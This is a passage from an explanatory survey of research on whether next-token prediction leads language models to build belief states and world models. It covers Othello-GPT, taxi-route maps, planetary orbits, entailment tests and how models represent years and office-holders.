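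The processes were far simpler than language, with at most five hidden states and three tokens. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a more realistic test, in which a hidden variable with eight states influenced natural-looking text. A regression could read an ideal observer's beliefs from the trained model's residual stream, though the model's version was noisier. A control model not trained on the altered text could predict the current state better than chance, but its activations did not match the ideal probabilities. Predicting a hidden state is therefore weaker evidence than matching the ideal probabilities for it.

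In a large language model, nobody knows the hidden states in advance, so researchers have to search for shapes, such as triangles, that look like sets of beliefs. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports such a search. A triangle alone is poor evidence, because several features that each cover part of one variable's range can also form a triangle. Both prediction and causal intervention supported the belief-state interpretation for only one group of features.

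### Keeping several beliefs at once

The wording of a real text depends on many hidden facts, such as the year, the country and the subject. With 50 possible years, 200 countries and 100 subjects, there are a million combinations. Giving each combination a probability takes 999,999 numbers, since the probabilities must add up to 1. Giving separate probabilities for the year, the country and the subject takes only 49 + 199 + 99 = 347.

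Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether a transformer learns separate beliefs about independent parts of a process or one joint belief. They ran five hidden processes side by side and combined their outputs into a single token, one of 432, whose label didn't show that it had five parts. It takes two numbers to describe the belief about each process, so five separate beliefs vary in 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, whereas a joint belief varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242.

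After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the network's activations. By the same measure, five separate beliefs should need 10 dimensions, and a joint belief should need 135. The network also tended to keep the beliefs separate when its residual stream had 480 dimensions, more than enough for a joint belief. It stored the five beliefs along nearly perpendicular directions, so it could change one with little effect on the others.

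Separate beliefs about hidden facts are as good as a joint belief only if the facts are independent given the text. Suppose dial-up was common in the United States in 1995 but only in 2005 in another country. The word "dial-up" then suggests either the United States in 1995 or the other country in 2005. Separate beliefs can record that both years and both countries are possible, but not which year goes with which country. If the text later names the country, only a predictor with a joint belief can use it to determine the year.

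Shai and colleagues created this kind of dependence by replacing some tokens with random ones. When they replaced a fifth of them, the network still ended up close to the ten-dimensional form, even though this form loses information. With more noise, the network moved to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps and added more only later. Real networks may therefore end up with beliefs that are slightly wrong but take much less space to store.

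### What a sufficient state guarantees

In *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, Hong (2026) examines what can be concluded from a network's hidden state and loss. If the next-token probabilities depend on the past only through k numbers, a hidden state of k numbers is enough for perfect next-token prediction. But if the hidden state merges contexts with different next-token probabilities, no output stage can separate them again, and Hong gives a formula for the resulting excess loss. For a network whose hidden state no longer records "dial-up" and which gives each president a probability of 0.5, the excess loss is the 0.28 bits calculated above.

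The theorem does not determine how a network stores the information. The network could store the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, or it could store their sum and difference, 1.0 and 0.6, and adjust its output stage to match. A probe might therefore find the belief about the year even if no single number in the activations is the probability of 1995.

Hong also proves that a perfect next-token predictor can carry extra numbers that its output stage ignores. Some newer systems run their hidden state forward for several steps without writing any tokens. In these systems, errors in the ignored numbers can build up without affecting the ordinary loss, so a low loss doesn't guarantee that the hidden reasoning stays accurate.

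Hong's condition is weaker than the one in computational mechanics, because it concerns only the next token. "01" and "10" could share a state under Hong's definition, since the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 after both. A network that processes the whole text again at every step could give them the same state at this point and different states later. Hong cautions that recovering next-token probabilities from a trained network's hidden state is evidence, but not proof, that the network meets the theorem's conditions.

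### Would different models arrive at the same representation?

If prediction forces a model to track hidden facts, then models trained on different data about the same facts might develop similar internal representations. Researchers call this the platonic representation hypothesis. *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) works out what should happen with pairs of artificial languages in which a hidden tree generates each sentence. The two languages share the rules for the tree's upper levels, which stand for meaning, but have different rules for the lower levels, which stand for vocabulary and grammar.

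The best possible predictor works up the tree from the observed words to the probabilities of possible meanings, then back down to the next word. If successive layers of a network carry out these steps, translations of the same sentence should have the most similar representations in the middle layers. Doshi and colleagues found this pattern in transformers trained on the artificial languages, even when they trained a separate network on each language.

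Similar representations are not always interchangeable, however. When one network learned both languages, a probe trained on the first language worked on the second only if the training text included enough sentences that mixed the two. Halving the share of mixed sentences roughly doubled the amount of training text needed, and without any mixed sentences, more text did not help. A probe that finds the year in English text might therefore fail on Polish text even if the model represents the year in both.

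The calculation supports the conclusion that if two languages share a hidden structure, good predictors of both will represent the shared part. It does not establish that real languages have this structure. Doshi and colleagues confirmed one new prediction in two models, Mistral-7B and OLMo-3-7B. When they removed from each layer whatever could be linearly predicted from the layer before, the activations for translated sentences became more alike across most layers. But that similarity could come from how people describe the world as well as from the world itself.

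*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) offers a proof for JEPAs, models that learn to predict their own representation of one view of a scene from another view. Its extension to next-token prediction is only heuristic, because the relevant result assumes that one encoder represents both views, whereas a language model represents the context and the next token differently. The extension suggests that language models should match vision models less closely than a well-trained JEPA would, because the beginning and end of a document share their author's style as well as their subject. A reply from November, *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (2026), argues that the original experiments do not satisfy the theorem's assumptions and so cannot support it.

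### What sentence probabilities reveal about meaning

Bender and Koller argued that a system cannot learn meaning from text alone. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) replied in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* with a proof about entailment. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is. For example, "Clinton won two presidential elections" entails "Clinton won a presidential election".

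Call these sentences x and y, and imagine speakers who choose at random among the sentences they believe. Then x entails y exactly when

p(x followed by y) = p(x followed by x).

In a situation where x is true and y is false, a speaker might say x twice but would never say x and then y. That situation therefore adds to the right side and not to the left, so the two sides can be equal only if no such situation is possible.

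Real people do not choose true sentences at random. Merrill and colleagues therefore proved a second version for speakers who try to be informative and brief, and who never tell listeners what they already know. In this version x entails y exactly when

p(x followed by y) / p(x, then the text ends) = p(y followed by y) / p(y, then the text ends).

Roughly, for x to entail y, y must be as redundant after x as it is after itself. A perfect model's probabilities would therefore reveal which sentences entail which. But estimating these probabilities by counting is hardly possible. Merrill and colleagues calculated that testing four-word sentences would take about 10 billion sentences of text, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, and that testing ten-word sentences would take ten million times as much. A trained model can generalise beyond counts, but training does little to improve its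 estimate of the probability of a repeated sentence, because people rarely write the same sentence twice in a row.

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on real models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2. On broad collections of sentence pairs, the scores distinguished entailment from non-entailment better than chance, and models that predicted text better generally did better. But the test worked in reverse, because a sentence was more likely after one that entails it, while the theory implies it should be less likely. The original version worked better only for some constructions, such as sentences with "and" or "or".

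The likely reason is that people repeat themselves. Merrill and colleagues searched books, news, reviews and other texts for sentences that already followed from the five sentences before them. Between 0.2 and 1.9 percent of sentences did, whereas speakers who avoid redundancy should produce fewer than 0.01 percent. Many repeated a point for emphasis, and others summed up a review or stated the conclusion of an argument. The models' probabilities therefore contained information about meaning, but extracting it requires a correct theory of why people write what they do. Even a perfect entailment test would not answer Bender and Koller's main point, because it relates sentences to one another and not to the things they describe.

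### Examples in a prompt as evidence

Large language models can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt without any change to their parameters, which is called in-context learning. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, explain this as the model updating a belief state. They assume that each training document has a hidden concept that governs what follows what. In a short biography, for example, a name usually leads to a nationality and then to an occupation. A model has to infer the concept to predict the document well.

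Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 found "Polish" the most likely next word. On this account, each example is evidence about the concept, just as "dial-up" was evidence about the year. The prediction is again a weighted average:

P(output | prompt) = sum over concepts of P(output | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

A prompt made of examples differs from a normal document, since a biography would be unlikely to jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that the prediction still becomes the best possible as the number of examples grows, if each example gives enough evidence about the concept to outweigh the unnatural jumps. The proof assumes that the model has learned the training distribution exactly and that the concept occurs in that distribution.

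They tested the idea on artificial text with five concepts. Transformers predicted better when the prompt had more examples or longer ones. The transformers failed to learn from examples if the training text had only one concept, or if its tokens followed one another at random. They also failed when the prompt used a concept that was not in the training text, so they were choosing among known concepts, not learning new ones. Similarly, a model that continues a number sequence may be picking out a familiar rule or working out a new one. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points, whereas an ideal predictor's accuracy would not depend on the order of independent clues.

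### Distinctions that never reach the text

A perfect predictor has to distinguish two possibilities only if they lead to different text. If the year affected only which president the text named, a predictor would have to distinguish Clinton's presidency from Bush's, but it could treat 1995 and 1998 as the same. It also wouldn't need to represent a fact about the writer that never affected the text.

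Even when a distinction matters, the mathematics does not determine what to call it. Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many hidden processes can produce the same tokens with the same probabilities. The theory therefore determines which contexts a predictor must keep apart, but not whether it does so with something we would recognise as a calendar. A variable such as "how old-fashioned the technology is" could separate some of the same contexts as the year. To tell the two variables apart, a researcher needs texts in which the technology does not match the year, such as a 2005 article by someone who still uses dial-up.

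Shai and colleagues expect a full belief state for natural language to have more dimensions than a transformer's residual stream, so a real model would have to leave something out. Leaving out a single clue such as "dial-up" hardly changes the average loss.

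## What training actually builds

An ideal predictor would end up with a belief state, but training does not directly optimize for one. The representations a real network learns depend on which parameter changes happened to reduce the loss during training.

### Short phrases come first

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compares predictors that only count words with language models at more than 1,400 points in training. The simplest predictor gives every word a probability equal to its overall frequency. The others use the previous one, two, three or four words. For example, a predictor that uses only the previous word favours "States" after "United".

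In all the models, predictions first came to resemble word frequencies, then counts of two-word sequences, and so on up to five words. The order was the same in transformers and two other kinds of network, and in models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Michaelov and colleagues also combined word frequency, five-word counts and the similarity in meaning between a word and its context into one formula. At its best, early in training, the formula accounted for 86 to 98 percent of the variation in a model's log-probabilities. Its fit then declined, most in the largest models, but it still accounted for at least half of the variation.

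Five-word counts can't reliably complete "In 1998, the president of the United States was ___" because they use only the last four words, "the United States was", and miss the year. A model has to use more than these counts to name Clinton reliably. The largest models began to outperform smaller ones on standard tests in the same phase that the formula's fit dropped, which suggests that they were picking up more complex patterns by then. Even a perfect predictor would tend to give common phrases high probabilities, so the high correlation with the counts doesn't show that models merely count words.

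### Why a network holds more than the next word needs

The small transformers in the belief-state experiments kept distinctions that made no difference to the next token, and large models do the same. If training rewarded each position only for the next token, we might expect the network to store only what helps predict that token. After "In 1998", for example, the next token is often a comma, and predicting a comma does not require knowing who was president.

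Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain this by following the gradient, which specifies for every parameter how the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. They pick one position in the text and one layer, take the residual stream vector there, and split the gradient into three parts:

- Direct learning comes from the loss on the next token and passes through the vector.
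- Pre-caching comes from the losses on later tokens and also passes through the vector, because later positions can read it through attention.
- Circuit sharing covers everything that does not pass through the vector. It still affects what the vector contains, because the network uses the same parameters at every position.

Direct learning at "1998" rewards only the prediction of the comma. But training can also lower the loss on "Clinton", several tokens later, by changing what the network stores at "1998", because later positions can use that information through attention. The network also applies the same parameters at every word, so those that help work out the president at "was", where the next word depends on it, can produce parts of the answer at other words, even where no prediction depends on them.

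To separate the three parts, Rofin and colleagues compute the gradient normally and then again with the vector held fixed, so that nothing can flow through it:

direct = ∇L(next) − ∇L(next, vector fixed)

pre-cached = ∇L(later) − ∇L(later, vector fixed)

shared = ∇L(all tokens, vector fixed)

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss on the tokens in brackets. The loss on earlier tokens cannot depend on the vector, so that loss appears only in the last line. If we add the three lines, the terms with the vector fixed cancel and the whole gradient remains.

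They then removed each route in turn, using two artificial tasks. In Majority, a text starts with ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three, and the next ten tokens repeat whichever was most common. Keeping a running tally doesn't help predict the first ten tokens, but it is essential for predicting the next ten. In Conditioned Majority, the answer is the token that most often came right after an "A". A two-layer network can solve this if the first layer marks each position that follows an "A" and the second layer collects the tokens at those positions.

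Rofin and colleagues removed pre-caching by stopping the loss at each position from influencing activations at other positions. Later positions could still use information from earlier ones, but training no longer encouraged the network to store information early for later use. They removed circuit sharing by using one set of parameters for the first ten positions and another for the rest. The table shows accuracy on the first answer token.

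| Training | Majority | Conditioned Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100% | 99% |
| Without circuit sharing | 100% | 100% |
| Without pre-caching | 100% | 76% |
| Without either | 96% | 76% |

Models do worse on Conditioned Majority without pre-caching because recording that the last token was an "A" doesn't help predict the next token anywhere in the text. Direct learning therefore never produces this record, so circuit sharing has nothing to pass on. When pre-caching and circuit sharing were both removed, probes were also least able to read the relevant information during the first ten tokens.

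The same intervention on a small model trained on children's stories raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, an increase of about 1.1 bits per token. Probes for parts of speech still worked about as well, so the network could learn simple grammar from predicting the next word alone. Pre-caching mattered more for a token's position in the whole story, which the network has to estimate from how far the plot has progressed.

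Retraining a large model in this way would take too much compute, so researchers studying Google's Gemma 2 removed single features at one token and compared the effect on the next prediction with the effect on later ones. The features with the largest difference between the two effects, in either direction, were disproportionately about computer code and the structure of text. Features that mattered mainly for later predictions were also less useful for predicting upcoming words from the activations than features that mattered mainly for the next one. A probe may therefore be able to predict a word several tokens in advance even if the model didn't plan it, because information that helps with one word often happens to help with the words after it.

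### A board game learned from lists of moves

The best-known test of whether prediction produces a model of the world uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show the current colour of each disc.

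In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on such lists. They treated each game as a sentence and each move as one of 60 words, one for every square except the four occupied at the start. They gave the network no rules and no picture of a board, and they did not train it to win. One version learned from four-fifths of a set of about 140,000 championship games, with the rest held back for testing. Another learned from 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves.

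On new games, the top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 percent of the time for the synthetic version and 5.17 percent for the championship version. For an untrained network, the figure was 93 percent. As a check against memorisation, another network's training data excluded every game that opened on the square C5, a quarter of all possible games. Its top prediction was still illegal only 0.02 percent of the time.

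Next they trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20 percent, compared with about 27 percent on an untrained network. A probe with one hidden layer got down to 1.7 percent on the synthetic version but stayed above 25 percent on the untrained network. The probe could not have worked out the board alone, or it would have done so from the untrained network too.

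Finally, they tested whether the network used this information. They chose a disc, such as a white one on E6, and adjusted the activations until the probe classified it as black. They repeated the adjustment in each layer from the fourth to the last, because the network otherwise partly restored the old colour from information computed earlier. If the network relied on the board the probe had found, it should now predict the moves that would be legal with a black disc on E6.

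After the intervention, the network's predictions closely matched the legal moves on the altered board. Li and colleagues counted as errors the legal moves that the network missed and the illegal ones it included. The intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. For boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is especially hard to explain by memory, since the network cannot have seen any game leading to such a board.

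The linear probes had failed because of how the researchers described the board. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that linear probes work if they are trained to distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's, rather than black from white. This makes sense because both players follow the same rules, so a network that represents discs as "mine" and "theirs" needs to learn the rules only once. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the training with seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5. They recovered the board layout with up to 99 percent accuracy and found that the models had learned very similar features.

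### Discs that do not affect the next move

In Othello, many discs don't affect which moves are currently legal. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) took networks trained on Othello moves and trained them further to output the board. The output boards often contained mistakes, but the incorrect boards frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the correct ones. The networks had recovered enough of the board to play legally, but were less reliable about the rest.

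Rofin and colleagues traced this to the gradient. They trained a smaller Othello network and called a disc useful if changing its colour would change the set of legal moves. In every layer, probes decoded useful discs more accurately than the others. They then repeated the training run exactly and added up how far each part of the gradient had moved the probe's reading towards its final value. Direct learning made a clearly positive contribution for useful discs, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.9 to 12.4. For the other discs, the interval ran from −4.7 to 2.7, so there was no reliable direct signal.

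The network learned about the other discs anyway, mainly through circuit sharing (2.9 to 9.9) and less through pre-caching (0.6 to 3.1). A disc that doesn't matter on this move may matter on the next, and the same parameters compute its colour both times. The evidence comes from a single training run and covers only the 16 central squares, but it explains both the board that Li and colleagues found and its weak spots.

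Vafa and colleagues also tested whether Othello networks would use the board in a new task. They randomly assigned each board a label of 0 or 1, trained a network further on a small sample of games with their labels, and examined the labels it predicted for other games. A network that uses the board should predict the same label for two different games that reach the same board, and should not systematically predict the same label for games that reach different boards.

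The transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, where 1 is perfect. A transformer not trained on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84. Four other kinds of network treated identical boards more consistently after learning Othello, but they also got worse at telling different boards apart, especially boards with the same legal moves. The interventions by Li and colleagues showed that a network uses its internal representation of the board to predict moves. These results are consistent with that finding, since they show that the networks did not carry the representation over to a new task.

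### Good directions from a bad map

Predicting legal moves is weak evidence that a model represents the board accurately. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a variant of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions without keeping track of anything.

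They therefore proposed two tests based on longer continuations. The compression test uses two histories that lead to the same situation, such as different routes to the same street corner on trips with the same destination. Anything that can follow one history can follow the other, so the model should accept the same continuations after both. The distinction test uses histories that lead to different situations and checks whether the model identifies the continuations that are possible after only one of them. On this test, precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are real, and recall is the share of real distinctions that the model makes.

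Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to transformers trained on directions for taxi rides through Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each text gave a start, a destination and a series of turns. The models were trained on different kinds of routes: shortest routes, routes that were shortest under simulated traffic, or random wandering. On new pairs of places, the model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97 percent of the time. Nearly every turn each model predicted was legal, and a probe could identify the current intersection with at least 91 percent accuracy.

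The table shows their scores and those of the two Othello networks on the new tests, where 1 is perfect. The last column shows the share of routes or games that stayed valid when the researchers replaced a tenth of the model's choices with random legal ones.

| Training text | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall | Valid after detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 8% |
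| Shortest routes with traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random routes | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Championship Othello | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 5% |
| Synthetic Othello | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 97% |

Vafa and colleagues also used the routes generated by the model trained on random walks to reconstruct the map they implied. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. Correct routes with random errors added at the model's error rate produced a map much closer to the real one, so the model's mistakes were not just random errors.

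The compression test is strict. A model fails on a pair of histories if even one of 30 sampled continuations is acceptable after one history but not the other. A continuation is acceptable if the model gives every turn in it a probability above 1 percent. A score of 0.10 therefore means that the model failed on 90 percent of the pairs, not that 90 percent of its continuations were wrong. A high score is possible, since the synthetic Othello network passed the same kind of test almost perfectly.

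The failures of the models trained on shortest routes are easier to explain. Their training text never contains a legal turn in the wrong direction, so a model could predict that text perfectly without giving such a turn any probability or learning what should follow it. Similarly, expert Othello players avoid bad moves, so records of their games leave out many legal ones. In both cases, the tests and the detours involve situations that are missing from the training text. Training on random moves covers far more of what the rules allow.

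The networks in the table also differ in how much text they were trained on, but that doesn't fully explain their results. The model trained on routes with traffic had 14 times as much text as the one trained on plain shortest routes, and many more parameters, yet its compression score was no better. Too little text doesn't explain the random-route result either, since that model confused its own histories half the time even though its training text included every kind of turn.

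Vafa and colleagues found similar problems in chatbots of the time. GPT-4 solved every puzzle about seating three people when the clues allowed only one arrangement. But when two different sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it treated follow-up statements the same way after both in only 21 percent of cases.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

In physics, quite different theories can lead to the same prediction. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and the same law applied to much else. A far harder question of the same kind is whether a model trained only on text from before relativity could arrive at the theory.

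In a 2025 paper, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving around a sun. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further on a small number of examples to predict the force on each planet. This should be easy for a network that already uses Newton's law, but the transformer's predictions were poor.

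They also ran a program that searches for a short formula to fit the network's answers. For five samples of solar systems, it returned five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force depended on cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), where m₁ is a mass, but not on the distance between the planet and the sun. When a comparison model received the true masses, positions and velocities as input, the same program recovered the correct law every time.

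The program returns the best short formula it can find, even if the answers it has to fit are mostly error, so its results are not evidence that the network contained five false laws of gravity. The experiment shows that near-perfect prediction of orbits had not given the network a law of force it could readily apply. Predicting the orbits didn't require one, because the simulation left out the planets' pull on one another. Every planet therefore followed an ellipse, and Kepler's method was enough.

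In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found evidence that transformers do use something like Kepler's method. They first identified a problem with the tokens. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a separate token, so the network had to learn from the data which intervals were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, and the best linear prediction of the coordinates from its token vectors had an R² of 0.86. Without accurate positions, the network could hardly compute distances.

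Liu and colleagues instead gave new transformers the coordinates as plain numbers, and added noise to past positions during training so that small errors would not build up. When the input was the last 100 positions, a linear probe could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When the input was only the last two positions, the probe could read the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9).

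A standard approximation from physics makes the second result less mysterious:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

A predictor given only two positions needs the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass, while one given a hundred can fit the curve and extend it. The longer history also gave more accurate predictions, so training favoured Kepler's method of fitting the orbit over Newton's method of computing forces. The researchers had to withhold earlier positions to get Newton's method. They relied on probes and didn't repeat the test on a new task, so we don't know whether the two-position network would have passed it.

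### A path that next-word training does not find

The orbit networks at least predicted well. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) introduces a simple task on which next-token training fails to produce even a good next-token predictor. The task is like finding a route on a map where several roads leave a central town and each passes through a string of villages without branching. The text lists the connections between places, names the central town as the start and the last village on one of the roads as the goal, and then gives the route, which the network has to learn to write.

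Only the first step is difficult. Several roads leave the centre, and a network has to trace the route back from the goal to choose the right one, which is easy because there is only one way to go at every village. But during training, the network is given the correct earlier places when it predicts each new one, a practice called teacher forcing. Once it has the first village, it can predict every later step by looking up the next place in the list of connections, without using the goal.

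Suppose there are five roads and a route of ten steps. A network that guesses the road and then uses the lookup has a loss of log₂ 5 = 2.3 bits on the first step and almost none on the other nine, an average of 0.23 bits per step. To reduce the first step's loss, the network would have to learn the whole backward search at once, because predicting the later steps no longer provides a training signal for any part of the search. Bachmann and Nagarajan call the lookup a Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unconscious cues.

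Transformers and Mamba, a different type of network, both failed on new maps of the same kind as those they had trained on. More training examples would not fix this, because the lookup works on all of them. An ideal predictor would still solve the task, so the claim that fails here is the one about learning.

One remedy is to hide the earlier places during training, so the network cannot use the lookup and has to predict the whole route at once. Bachmann and Nagarajan found that this worked in some settings, but *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that it did not work consistently. *Looking beyond the next token* (Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proposes rearranging the training text instead.

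### Predicting several tokens at once

A milder change is multi-token prediction, in which the network still predicts the next token but also predicts the ones after it, only during training. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, argue that this should bring a network closer to a belief state. If two histories are followed by different next tokens but the same token after that, ordinary training tends to push the network's internal states for them apart. Training it to predict two steps ahead also pulls those states together. In tests on artificial maps, states with a shared future did become more similar.

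The same pull can create connections that do not exist. Suppose the training text contains the routes A → C → E and B → D → E. A network that learns to predict two steps ahead learns that A leads to E. Because D also leads to E, the network may also strengthen the step from A to D, which never appears in the text. Zhong and colleagues confirmed this in a very small model. In a larger model trained on random maps, predicting four tokens at a time lowered the total probability the model gave to legal steps from 99.5 to 98.5 percent, and a route fails if a single step is wrong.

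They therefore added two penalties. The more important one requires the network's internal forecast of a later state to match the state it reaches after reading the tokens in between, so that it cannot skip the intermediate steps. On the Manhattan task with shortest routes, ordinary training gave a compression score of 0.108. Predicting eight tokens raised it to 0.114, which is within the margin of error. Adding the penalties raised it to 0.143, meaning that the network recognised more often that two routes had led to the same place. The share of routes that survived occasional detours also rose, from 69 to 73 percent. But precision on the distinction test fell from 0.357 to 0.285, meaning that more of the differences the network drew between places were false.

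## Dates, the current year and who held which office

The Othello and Manhattan networks were small, and each learned from a single kind of text. For large models trained on ordinary writing, much of the evidence about dates comes from facts that change. "The capital of France is" continues the same way in almost any modern text, but "The president of the United States is" continues with Reagan in an article from 1985, Clinton in one from 1998 and Obama in one from 2012. A model that ignores dates can only give each president a probability based on how often the name follows those words. To predict the name more accurately, a model has to take the year into account.

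In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) call this spreading of probability "averaging" and describe two related problems. The web has more documents from recent years than from earlier ones, so a model may fail to memorise facts from a period with few documents. People also keep using a model for years after its training ends, and it should then be less confident about who is governor of Alaska than about the state's capital, which is unlikely to have changed.

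### A dataset of facts with dates

To measure these effects, Dhingra and colleagues built TempLAMA from the November 2020 version of Wikidata, a public database of facts. They found 482,000 facts that began or ended after 2010 and chose the nine relations, such as the team someone plays for, with the most subjects whose answer had changed. They then wrote a fill-in-the-blank sentence for each relation and made a separate query for each year from 2010 to 2020, for a total of 50,310 queries. For example, the answer to "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for ___" should be Real Madrid in 2012 and Juventus in 2019.

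Researchers tested two versions of T5, a Google model that fills in blanks, after further training on news from 2010 to 2018. One version got the news without dates, and the other got the same text with a label such as "year: 2014" in front. On questions about 2010 to 2018, the undated version scored 28.1 and the dated version 29.6, on a scale where 100 means that every word of every answer is right. On questions about 2019 and 2020, they scored 19.8 and 22.2. When only the dated version was right, the undated one had often named whichever team or person was more prominent over the whole period, as would be expected if it averaged across years.

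The gain from the dates is small, and the dataset may be part of the reason. *Towards Benchmarking and Improving the Temporal Reasoning Capability of Large Language Models* (Tan, Ng and Bing, 2023) reports that for 70.69 percent of TempLAMA's questions, the right answer is the one that is correct most often for that subject. Real Madrid, for instance, is a correct answer for Ronaldo in nine of the eleven years. A program could therefore get about 71 percent right without using the year, so a fair test of office-holders has to include years in which the usual answer is wrong.

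### Two routes from the year to the answer

Niwa and colleagues ruled out this shortcut by keeping only subjects for which a model gave different, correct answers for at least two years. Their experiment, which copied activations between prompts, is part of a longer study that traces information about the year from the start of "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" to the last word.

The researchers began with attention knockout. If blocking one position from attending to "2010" lowers the probability of "Real Madrid", the model was using that connection. They blocked each connection in nine neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking attention to "2010" from the tokens of Ronaldo's name lowered the probability most in the early to middle layers. Blocking it from the last word, "for", lowered the probability from the middle layers onwards, and blocking it from "played" made little difference.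 The year therefore reaches the answer both through Ronaldo's name and directly at the last word.

The copying experiment tests the first route by moving the state at the end of Ronaldo's name from the 2010 run into the 2020 run. Niwa and colleagues compared this state with a generic shift for the year, estimated from other subjects. For this comparison, they blocked all attention to the year, so the date could come only from the altered state. The real 2010 state recovered between 24 and 38 percent of the difference between the two runs, depending on the model. The generic shift reproduced no more than about a quarter of that effect, recovering at most 10 percent of the difference, and nothing in one model.

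This makes sense if most of the selection happens at the name. A signal that means only "2010" can't favour Real Madrid, because the same year goes with different teams for different players. But the test covers only a shift that is identical for all subjects, so a year signal that varied somewhat between subjects would have failed it too.

The rest of the sentence determines how the model uses the subject's state. Niwa and colleagues replaced "played for" with another relation and selected the 10 percent of attention heads whose attention to the name changed most. Removing what these heads read from the name changed the model's top answer in 52 to 67 percent of prompts, compared with 8 to 12 percent for similar heads chosen at random.

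On the second route, the last word's position attends directly to the year. The researchers took only the contribution of attention to "2010" at that position and added it to the 2020 run. This recovered 37 to 49 percent of the difference between the runs when the feed-forward networks at the last word could respond, and at most 1 percent when their outputs were frozen. The feed-forward networks in the upper layers therefore turn what attention delivers into a preference for a team.

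The two routes work largely independently. When the researchers allowed only one at a time, the separate effects added up to within 7 percent of the joint effect in all four models. Together, the routes accounted for 69 to 90 percent of the year's influence. When the prompt asked which position a person held, 64 to 75 percent of the effect came through the subject, compared with 20 to 46 percent for prompts about sports teams. Niwa and colleagues don't know why. Their prompts about positions name the person and ask for the office, so the split might be different for a prompt that names the office and asks for the person, such as "In 1998, the president of the United States was".

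Word order matters as well, because a transformer's attention at each word covers only that word and earlier ones. In "Cristiano Ronaldo, in 2010, played for", the model's representation of the name could not include information about the year. The study used only English prompts that begin with the year, and only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

### Attention heads for time

Park and colleagues looked for the attention heads that handle dates. For each fact in a set, they estimated how much each part of the network contributed to the right answer and kept the parts above a threshold. Some facts depended on the year, such as who was president of Argentina in 1999, 2004 or 2009. Others did not, such as the number of sides of a triangle. In the chat version of Llama 2, one head in layer 15 and one in layer 18 were among the parts kept for almost every fact that depended on the year,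 and for none of the others.

Switching off both heads lowered the average probability of the right answer on dated facts from 29.7 to 25.6 percent. In Qwen1.5, switching off one such head lowered it from 22.4 to 19.8 percent. For facts without a date, the probability changed by only a tenth of a percentage point in either model. These "temporal heads" are therefore specialised, but the models keep most of their recall of dated facts without them, even Phi-3-mini, which had the largest drop. In the test on South Korean presidents, confusion was greatest around the changes of president from 2002 to 2003 and from 2007 to 2008.

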